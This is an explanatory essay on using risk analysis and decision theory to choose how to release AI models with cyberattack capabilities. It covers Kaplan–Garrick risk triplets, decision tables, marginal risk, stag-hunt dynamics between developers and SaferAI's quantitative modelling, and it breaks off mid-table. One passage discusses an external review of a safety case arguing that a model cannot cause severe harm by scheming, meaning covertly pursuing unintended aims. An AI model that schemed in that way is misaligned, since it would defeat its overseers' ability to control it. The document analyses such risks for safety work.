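# From an Identified AI Risk to a Decision: Using Risk Analysis and Decision Theory to Choose a Response

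## What a risk statement lacks and a decision needs

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how much damage would follow. Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions when their results depend on facts the chooser does not know. People who build or regulate artificial intelligence need both, because knowing that an AI system could cause harm is not enough to decide what to do about it.

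Cyberattacks illustrate the gap between stating a risk and deciding how to respond. AI models have become skilled at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Defenders want that skill as much as criminals do. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers.

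Developers with models of this kind knew of roughly the same danger but responded in quite different ways, so knowing the danger was not enough to determine a response. OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of approved security customers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview generally available and put it to defensive use instead. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra, a general-purpose model, but kept the strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November Anthropic held back a newer model for six weeks while it worked on safeguards. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that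 make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers the safety worries this raises.

### Three questions about risk

A definition of risk that AI researchers still use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a "triplet": a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do. The risk is the complete list of triplets:

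R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, … , ⟨s_N, p_N, x_N⟩}

For an AI model, one line might describe criminals using it to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and give the chance of this happening within a year and the loss if it did. Another line might describe a theft from a bank. Because no list is complete, Kaplan and Garrick add a line N + 1 for everything the analyst has not thought of, and they insist that it should get a probability too. The analyst has a little evidence for estimating that probability, since nothing of the kind has happened yet.

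They separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is very risky in a rowboat but not in a large liner. A model that can write exploits is also a hazard, and its risk depends on who can access it and what obstacles they face. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of current practice. Developers publish scores for what their models can do. These scores are inputs to a risk model, but they don't measure harm or its likelihood, so they are a poor basis for a decision.

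Kaplan and Garrick define risk as "probability and consequence" and reject the common definition, probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for very different risks. A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion give the same product, yet few people would treat them as the same predicament. To keep the difference visible, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve gives, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Where the analyst is unsure of the curve itself, Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence. The analyst can then be, say, 90% confident that damage of a given size or worse will occur no more often than a stated frequency.

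The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. This definition leaves out the scenario.

Suppose an analyst has filled in the whole list for a model without mistakes. The developer would know every way the model could do harm if released, and how likely and how severe each harm would be, but would still not know whether to release the model.

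A risk statement leaves out, among other things, the other options. Kaplan and Garrick assume "a certain course of action (or inaction)" in their first question, so each list of triplets describes only one option. Releasing the model to everyone and releasing it to fifty banks therefore need separate lists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so it is wrong to picture AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

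The list also lacks an aim. It has a column for damage but none for benefit, and it doesn't set how much of one kind of damage is worth accepting to avoid another. It does reflect some values, since someone had to decide what counts as damage, and Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds at once, such as lives and property. But if there are more deaths on one side and more destroyed property on the other, the list doesn't rank the two.

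Even when a risk is severe, the step from "this is dangerous" to "do not do it" relies on a further premise, that something better is available. Kaplan and Garrick considered an objection much like this one, that nobody should build a reactor that could melt down in unforeseen ways. Their answer seems right. Whatever people do instead of building the reactor carries risks too, and the list of those risks is just as incomplete. They therefore recommend asking, "What are my options, what are the costs, benefits, and risks of each?"

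### The decision table

Decision theory provides a way to structure the choice of a response to a risk. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) lists what the decision-maker must specify: a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and a measure of how good each option would be in each state. An option is anything the decision-maker can do, including waiting or gathering evidence. A state is a way the world might be that affects how an option turns out and that the decision-maker does not control. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of choosing whether to live on a boat, where the states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. The problem can be written as a table with options as rows, states as columns, and an outcome in each cell. This layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The Stanford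 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains his 1954 theory.

The release example puts an AI risk into this form. A developer has finished a model that might help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Nobody has built this model, and its numbers serve only to show how the methods work. The developer has four options:

- open release, which means publishing the model for anyone to download and run;
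- release with safeguards, where the public can use the model but filters block requests that look like attacks;
- limited release to vetted users, such as security firms;
- withholding the model altogether.

The developer does not know the model's uplift, the increase in attackers' ability or activity from an AI system. Criminals with access to the model could do little more than they can already in the low-uplift state, but a great deal more in the high-uplift state. The developer cannot pick the state because the model and the criminals' existing abilities are already fixed when it makes its choice. It can only affect how many criminals get access, which the harm figures reflect.

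All the figures are in millions of US dollars, over one year, for society as a whole. Net value is benefit minus harm.

| Option | Benefit | Harm, low uplift | Harm, high uplift | Net value, low uplift | Net value, high uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open release | 400 | 50 | 2,000 | 350 | −1,600 |
| Release with safeguards | 340 | 10 | 440 | 330 | −100 |
| Limited release to vetted users | 150 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
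| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option's benefits are the same in both states. Open release has the largest benefit, 400, because everyone can use the model for any purpose. Safeguards reduce this by 60 because filters also block some honest users; Shao notes that the restrictions on general-purpose models can block legitimate security work. The safeguards also prevent about four-fifths of the harm. Limited release forgoes most of the benefit and still does harm of 100 in the high-uplift state, because a vetted customer can lose a password or employ a thief. Withholding is the baseline, set at zero. Criminals would still attack with other tools if the model were withheld, but the harm columns include only the harm the model would add.

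The developer had to choose the aim "for society as a whole." A company that counted only its own revenue would write different numbers in the same cells, perhaps leaving out most of the 2,000. Decision theory allows either aim because, as Dominitz and Manski explain, it takes the decision-maker's preferences as given, even where an observer would call them unethical.

Unlike a list of triplets, the table shows which option is best at each level of uplift. If the developer knew that uplift was low, open release would be best, though it beats release with safeguards by only 20. If it knew that uplift was high, limited release would be best and open release would be a disaster. The harm that the model could do is the same as in the previous section, but the table lists the consequences of each option so that they can be compared.

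Withholding comes out worse than limited release in both columns, by 150 and by 50. Decision theorists say that limited release dominates it, and Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a dominated option should be ruled out. However, this result depends on the table's values and on which states it includes. If leaks from vetted users did harm of more than 150 in the high-uplift state, limited release would fall below zero there and withholding would be better in that state. Dominitz and Manski also warn that a decision-maker who leaves out realistic states will wrongly classify some options as dominated. Adding a third state, in which a foreign intelligence service steals the model from one of the vetted firms, might mean that withholding is no longer dominated. The table therefore doesn't establish that a real developer is wrong to withhold a model.

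Simplifying the risks this way also loses information. Each harm figure reduces a whole risk curve to a single number, which Kaplan and Garrick warned against. A harm of 2,000 could be a very large number of small frauds or a few weeks without electricity in one city, and both would have the same figure in the table.

None of the three remaining options is best in both columns, so the developer needs another way to choose among them. If it can assign a probability to each state, it can calculate each option's expected value, which is the average of the option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility is the same kind of average, but it measures how good each outcome is for the decision-maker. It allows for risk aversion, since a loss of 1,600 may count as more than sixteen times as bad as a loss of 100.

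### Three conditions of knowledge

Whether the developer can put a probability on each state depends on what it knows, and here it helps to keep three conditions apart.

Sometimes the probabilities are known, and the standard example is a lottery with a thousand numbered tickets. The release example would be close to this if hundreds of similar models had already been released and someone had recorded how often uplift was high. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called the case of known probabilities "risk". Confusingly, Kaplan and Garrick use the same word for any list of scenarios with probabilities, however the analyst got them.

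More often, the possible states are clear enough but their probabilities are unknown. Knight called this "uncertainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she must still judge whether they apply to this mountain on this day. A developer is in the same position if it accepts both columns of the table and every figure in it but has no record of comparable releases.

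Some theorists doubt that this is a separate condition. For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability measures a person's confidence, which the person can always state by comparison with a lottery. For example, someone might be as confident of an event as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower out of 1,000. When data run short, Kaplan and Garrick say, there is nothing to use except probability. Savage gave this view its strongest support by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Writing about missing data, Dominitz and Manski object that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one set of probabilities over another, and that a precise number therefore conveys a certainty nobody has. Both sides can agree that the developer could name a figure if pressed, but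 they disagree about whether to base a decision on a figure with so little evidence behind it. Decision theorists have also devised rules that don't use probabilities.

Dominitz and Manski use "deep uncertainty" simply for states without probabilities, but the broader definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, fits AI better. Uncertainty is deep when the experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. In the release example, a security researcher might deny that "low" and "high" cover the possibilities, because criminals could take a year to learn to use the model and then improve quickly. An insurer might think the 2,000 should be 10,000. A patients' group might refuse to weigh cancelled operations against programmers' saved hours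 at any rate of exchange. The parties would then have no shared table from which to choose a row.

Decisions about advanced AI rarely fit the first of these descriptions, in which the odds are known. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data and to the way developers produce the models. Training fits billions of numbers to data, and engineers have no blueprint from which to predict the result. But different parts of a single decision can fit different descriptions. Insurers have years of records on what a ransomware attack costs a hospital, but nobody has such records on how many more attacks there would be if a new model became available to everyone next month.

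## Stating the decision: who chooses, among what, compared with what

The table in the release example depends on several choices made before estimating any probabilities. It counts gains and losses for society as a whole, lists four options, compares each with withholding, and stops after one year. People who agree completely about what the model can do may still rank the options differently if they make other choices. Suppose first that the chance of high uplift is 20%.

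### Who decides

At that probability, open release has an expected harm of 440 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 2,000), and release with safeguards has an expected harm of 96. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives an expected value of −40 for open release and 244 for release with safeguards, so release with safeguards is clearly the better of the two for society.

A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will choose differently. Suppose it keeps all the benefits and bears 5% of the harm, while hospitals, banks and their insurers bear the rest. Open release is then worth 400 − 22 = 378 to the developer, and release with safeguards is worth 340 − 5 = 335, so it publishes the model even though it has not misjudged the risk. It would still prefer open release until the chance of high uplift passed about 76%.

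Safeguards reduce benefits by 60 and expected harm by 344. The developer would therefore choose them once it bore more than 60/344, or about 17%, of the harm. Fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums can all raise its share.

The people who decide and the people whose interests are supposed to count are often different. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on a risk assessment and the deployment plans that follow from it. Its stated aim is for the models' benefits to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Outsiders have good reason to check whose harm the company counted, even if it holds that aim sincerely.

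Listing the affected people is harder for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything, than for a product with one use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an engineering standard whose list for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. The paper also finds that organisations make little use of the few methods for involving affected people.

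### Which options

Suppose the developer's board receives a paper that lists two options, releasing the model openly or withholding it. Open release is worth −40 to society and withholding is worth 0, so the board withholds the model. If the paper had also listed limited release, worth 130, and release with safeguards, worth 244, the board would have chosen release with safeguards, and society would have been better off by 244.

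A board that considers too few options can also take too much risk. If the chance of high uplift were 10%, open release would be worth 155, and a board that saw only the two extremes would choose it, even though release with safeguards would be worth 287. Amodei recalls concluding, early in his career, that the question was how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

Anthropic chose an intermediate option for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. It also gave access to more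 than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Project Glasswing was a limited release with a subsidy to increase its benefits. Release with safeguards was not yet possible. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release of a model with these abilities. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. If an option is missing because nobody has built it yet, building it belongs on the list of options.

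Anthropic reported that by late May it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Withholding the model would have meant giving up that benefit. But the count does not measure how many attacks the project prevented, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic found that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. In October it began offering vetted security professionals three tiers of access. "Limited release" therefore covers several options, which differ in who gets access and how much the filters block.

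### Compared with what

An estimate of harm needs a baseline, a description of what would happen without the action being assessed. Marginal risk is the harm that the action adds to that baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to measure it. The analyst uses historical rates and incident reports to estimate each step of an attack by criminals without language models, then estimates the same steps with the model. The difference is the marginal risk. This method works less well for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no equivalent without AI.

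The difference should be stated in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A developer that measures marginal risk avoids treating every crime committed with its model as a crime that the model caused. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to models that anyone can download. A model that only copies abilities already cheap and easy to get elsewhere adds very little risk. But the framework notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

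It is less obvious whether the baseline should include other companies' AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

In the release example, this choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a rival has already published a similar model, so that three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway. Safeguards still cost 60, but they now prevent harm of only 10 in the low-uplift state and 390 in the high-uplift state, instead of 40 and 1,560. They are now worth their cost only if the chance of high uplift is above 13%, compared with 1.3% when all the harm counted. At 20%, the developer should still use safeguards, although their advantage over open release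 shrinks from 284 to 26. At 10%, it should drop them.

This calculation is misleading because it counts only a quarter of the harm but all of the benefits. If criminals can use the rival's model, so can honest programmers, so some of the benefit would exist anyway. If only a quarter of the benefit were additional to what the rival's model provides, the loss from safeguards would be 15 instead of 60, and the figure would fall back to 1.3%. A developer that includes a rival's model in the baseline for harm should also include it in the baseline for benefits.

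*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparison with rivals. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

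This is difficult to confirm. Companies struggle to measure their own models' abilities, let alone a competitor's, and some safeguards can't be detected from a model's behaviour. The company also has to predict what attackers will do. The claim that three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway assumes that criminals would switch to the rival's model, but they may not have heard of it or may find it hard to set up. The claim also assumes that they gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

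The reasoning is more clearly wrong for accidents. If one chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second careless chatbot with its own users will hurt additional people.

Even when each developer measures its marginal risk correctly, the results can be bad if they all act on it. A commenter on the essay *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The outcome depends on whichever developer builds it first. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so each can truthfully claim to add only 2.88 percentage points. Together, those claims add up to less than 9 points, which leaves out about nine-tenths of the total risk.

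The baseline can also rise gradually. If every new model may add 5% to the harm that existing models make possible, the total doubles in about fifteen releases, though no single release appears to be the cause. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases by comparison with earlier ones. Companies might even include models that their competitors have not built yet in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

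Some courts have rejected this kind of excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. If courts treated AI developers the same way, the developer that now bears 5% of the harm would bear more of it and have a stronger reason to choose safeguards.

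Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release will change, but it can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, so a developer should report both. Anthropic's policy partly does this by committing the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

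### When rivals and attackers respond

In the release example, limited release dominates withholding. Dominance arguments normally assume that the choice of option does not change how likely each state is, so they still depend on probabilities even though they seem not to. A shopkeeper who forgot this could reason that locking up is pointless because it is a nuisance whether or not burglars rob the shop tonight, even though locking up makes a robbery less likely.

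The expected value of an option *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *v*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state if the developer takes the option, and *v*(*a*, *s*) is the value of the outcome. If the probabilities are the same for every option, an option that is better in every state must have the higher expected value. If they differ between options, it may not.

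Uplift causes no difficulty here, because the developer's choice cannot change it. Even if it could, limited release would still be the better choice, since its worst outcome, 50, is better than any outcome of withholding. However, the developer's choice could change how a rival behaves. Suppose a rival might publish an equally capable model without safeguards, and that society would then lose 500 whatever the developer does. This time the table includes that loss and averages over the two levels of uplift.

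| Option | Rival does not publish | Rival publishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limited release to vetted users | 130 | −370 |
| Withholding | 0 | −500 |

Limited release is ahead by 130 in both columns. But suppose news of it would encourage the rival to publish, so that the chance of the rival publishing is 50% after a limited release and 10% otherwise. Limited release is then worth 130 − 250 = −120, and withholding is worth −50. Withholding is the better choice, despite being worse in both columns, whenever limited release raises the rival's chance of publishing by more than 26 percentage points (130/500). Strictly speaking, the rival's decision is not a state, because the developer can influence it.

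When people react to the option the developer chooses, the analyst can often account for this by estimating a separate probability for each option. For example, the analyst can estimate how many criminals will move to another tool when a filter blocks them. If the other side is also trying to predict what the developer will do, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to choose, and the analyst needs game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on one another.

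Suppose two developers each have a copy of the model from the release example, and both want what is best for society. Each can release it openly or with safeguards. Criminals use whichever model has weaker protection, so one open release does as much harm as two. The table gives the total expected value for society.

| | Rival uses safeguards | Rival releases openly |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Developer uses safeguards** | 584 | 300 |
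| **Developer releases openly** | 300 | 360 |

The result is best when both developers use safeguards. But if the rival will release openly, the developer's safeguards cost 60 and prevent nothing, so the developer should release openly too. Two well-meaning developers can end up at 360 because each expects the other to be careless. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

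The discussion under *marginal risk is bs* contrasts the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The two developers would face a prisoner's dilemma if each kept its own benefits and bore a quarter of the total harm, and if each model did half the harm independently of the other. If its rival used safeguards, a developer would then get 333 from open release and 316 from using safeguards. If its rival released openly, it would get 290 from open release and 273 from using safeguards. Both would therefore release openly and get 290 each, although they would get 316 each if both used safeguards.

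In the stag hunt, each developer will keep its safeguards if it is confident that the other will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not help, because each developer gains 17 by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does. To get both to keep their safeguards, someone has to change the payoffs, for example with fines.

Anthropic has rewritten its policy to address this kind of problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that depends partly on what other developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not yet happened.

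One of the new commitments would suit a stag hunt. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can do so. But Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its competitors meet this condition.

People often defend building a dangerous system by saying that someone else will build it anyway. This is a claim about how a rival would respond, so evaluating it requires the probability that the rival publishes if the developer goes ahead and the probability that the rival publishes if the developer holds back. If both are 90%, limited release keeps its lead of 130. If they are 90% and 50% respectively, limited release adds an expected loss of 200 through the rival, which is more than the 130 it gains. People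 who say "anyway" are assuming that the two probabilities are equal, and that assumption needs evidence.

It also matters when others will have the same abilities. Anthropic expected others, some of them less careful, to match the abilities of Mythos Preview before long. It treated this as a reason to restrict the model, so that defenders would have time to fix flaws first. Even if a rival is certain to publish, open release isn't necessarily better than release with safeguards. At a 20% chance of high uplift, safeguards were still worth having when three-quarters of the harm was going to happen anyway.

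### Which harms, over what period, and by what date

The harm columns in the release example cover only cyberattacks. That is enough to choose cyber safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model also has to consider what else people will do with it, such as asking it for medical advice.

The table also covers only one year. If criminals took that long to learn to use the model, the table would show hardly any harm and would favour open release. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so both the harm and the benefits of open release continue beyond that year. Later users can also retrain the model and weaken its protections, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats a comparison made at the time of release as incomplete.

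The decision-maker also needs to know when it must choose, because the deadline determines which options it has. A developer that must decide by Friday cannot run a three-month trial with vetted users. If it lets the deadline pass without deciding, it has in effect chosen to withhold the model for now.

All of this should come before anyone tests the model. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend designing evaluations backwards from the decision. The designer first asks who will use the result and for what, then describes the threat, identifies the ability the threat depends on, and sets the level at which that ability becomes dangerous.

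In Gekker and colleagues' worked example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official considers only the coming year and one jurisdiction, so nobody needs to test for attacks on nuclear plants if the jurisdiction has none. Gekker and colleagues then narrow the threat to insiders, meaning developers who already work at the infrastructure. Insiders can program and know the site, so there is little use in testing whether the AI can write ordinary software or scout a target from outside. They lack the ability to move from one machine to others on the network while running malicious code. The AI becomes dangerous if it can help them do this with a high probability of escaping standard security software. Experts should agree on that threshold before the results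 are in, because a dispute afterwards does far more damage.

When a developer does not state the decision, even careful evidence can be hard to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers thought the argument unusually explicit for one published by a developer. But after reading the safety case alongside the company's safety framework and its published description of the model, they could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

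The reviewers also found the harms, the scope of deployment and the period unclear. Google DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The paper covered "internal deployment", which could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Gmail. It was also unclear how long the conclusion would hold, because developers want to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. A reader who accepted every test result would still not have known which uses of the model the results justified, or for how long.

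## Modelling the path from hazard to harm

In the release example, open release causes harm of 50 if uplift is low and 2,000 if it is high. A real developer would have to estimate these figures. To get from a model's test scores to dollars of harm per year, an analyst has to specify who would use the model and against whom, what they would have to do, how often they would succeed and how much each success would cost.

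Touzet and colleagues divide this work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from the hazard to the harm, and risk estimation, which estimates the likelihood and size of the harm. They argue that analysts need both, because estimates made without scenarios miss much of the risk, and weighing trade-offs requires numbers. Safety engineers in older industries combine the two in diagrams that include probabilities.

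### Trees and networks

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the harm is that a hospital cannot read its patient records for a day. This happens only if the main system and the backup both fail. The main system fails if there is a ransomware attack or a hardware fault. If the yearly chances of these are 5% and 2%, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%. If the backup fails one time in ten, the hospital's chance of losing access to its records in a given year is 0.069 × 0.1, or roughly 0.7%. Engineers call these "and" and "or" conditions gates. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its causes, while an OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each cause does not occur and subtracts the result from one.

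An event tree runs forwards, from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. Suppose a hospital employee opens a malicious attachment. Security software stops it 80% of the time. When it doesn't, staff have a 50% chance of isolating the infected computer in time. If they are too late, the hospital has a 90% chance of restoring its systems within a day. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives an 80% chance of no damage, a 10% chance of losing one computer, a 9% chance of a day's disruption and a 1% chance of a long outage.

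The fault tree above treats the backup as failing independently of the main system, but an attacker who has locked one may have locked the other. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes.

Suppose an attack has two steps, getting into a network and spreading through it. Half of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 20% of the time. The whole attack then has a 34% chance of success (half of 0.8 × 0.8 plus half of 0.2 × 0.2). Multiplying the average chance of success at each step, 50%, gives only 25%. This is too low because an attacker who has managed the first step is probably skilled, which raises the chance of success at the second step to 68%.

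### Coarse bands or detailed steps

These tools suit systems that engineers can break down into parts. An analyst can assess a power grid by diagramming its generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern AI has no such parts and can fail in ways nobody has diagrammed. They compare assessing AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

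One approach is to cover a wide range of hazards roughly. The assessor goes through the system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each one, the assessor supposes that it reaches the highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The assessor also considers competence and incompetence together, since a system that plans well but misunderstands its safety rules can carry out a dangerous plan efficiently.

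Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in bands that span whole orders of magnitude, because there are no failure records to support finer estimates. The likelihood of a scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm. The British government's National Risk Register similarly uses broad categories to compare pandemics with cyberattacks.

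Whether a band is precise enough depends on the decision. In the release example, safeguards are better than open release if the chance of high uplift is above 1.3%, so an estimate of "10% to 100%" is enough to choose them. If a rival's model raised that threshold to 13%, the same band would be too wide to settle the choice. A band also can't show which step of an attack would be easiest to obstruct. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of detail, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

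### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, took the opposite approach in December 2025 with *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which describes how to model a few scenarios in detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

The analyst first chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then removing combinations that are unrealistic or have rarely occurred. In the cyber case, Murray and colleagues narrowed 560 combinations to nine, including phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) by amateurs, ransomware attacks on companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states.

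Second, the analyst breaks each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate. The basic formula is

annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × harm per success.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so

P(success) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₙ | e₁, … , eₙ₋₁),

where eᵢ means that the attacker succeeds at step *i*, and the bar means "given". Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have worked, which is how the formula avoids the mistake of multiplying averages. For the steps, Murray and colleagues drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives. They kept an objective only if failing at it would end the attack, and tried not to count the same obstacle twice.

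In an invented case, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. The 2% might come from three steps with chances of 40%, 25% and 20%, multiplied together.

The third part is the baseline, which is the same calculation for attackers without AI. The records behind it are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide what happened to them, so an expert reviews each baseline. SaferAI tested this review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

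The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system relevant to the quantities in the formula. Studies of how people perform with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date. SaferAI instead used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It looked for benchmarks that researchers accept, with tasks that resemble the attack steps and on which the best AI models still score well below the maximum. Murray and colleagues picked two from more than 20 candidates. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

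Fifth, experts estimate the uplift by judging what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Working alone, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies within that range. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, helps reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons and make a second set of estimates, which the analyst combines.

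IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Eliciting estimates this way is slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and mention a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants that took several hundred experts several years. For a single ransomware scenario, each of SaferAI's experts had to provide 50 sets of estimates, covering ten quantities at each of five levels of difficulty.

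In the invented case, suppose the experts conclude that AI would raise the four quantities by factors of 1.3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2.

| | Without AI | Factor | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 1.3 | 130 |
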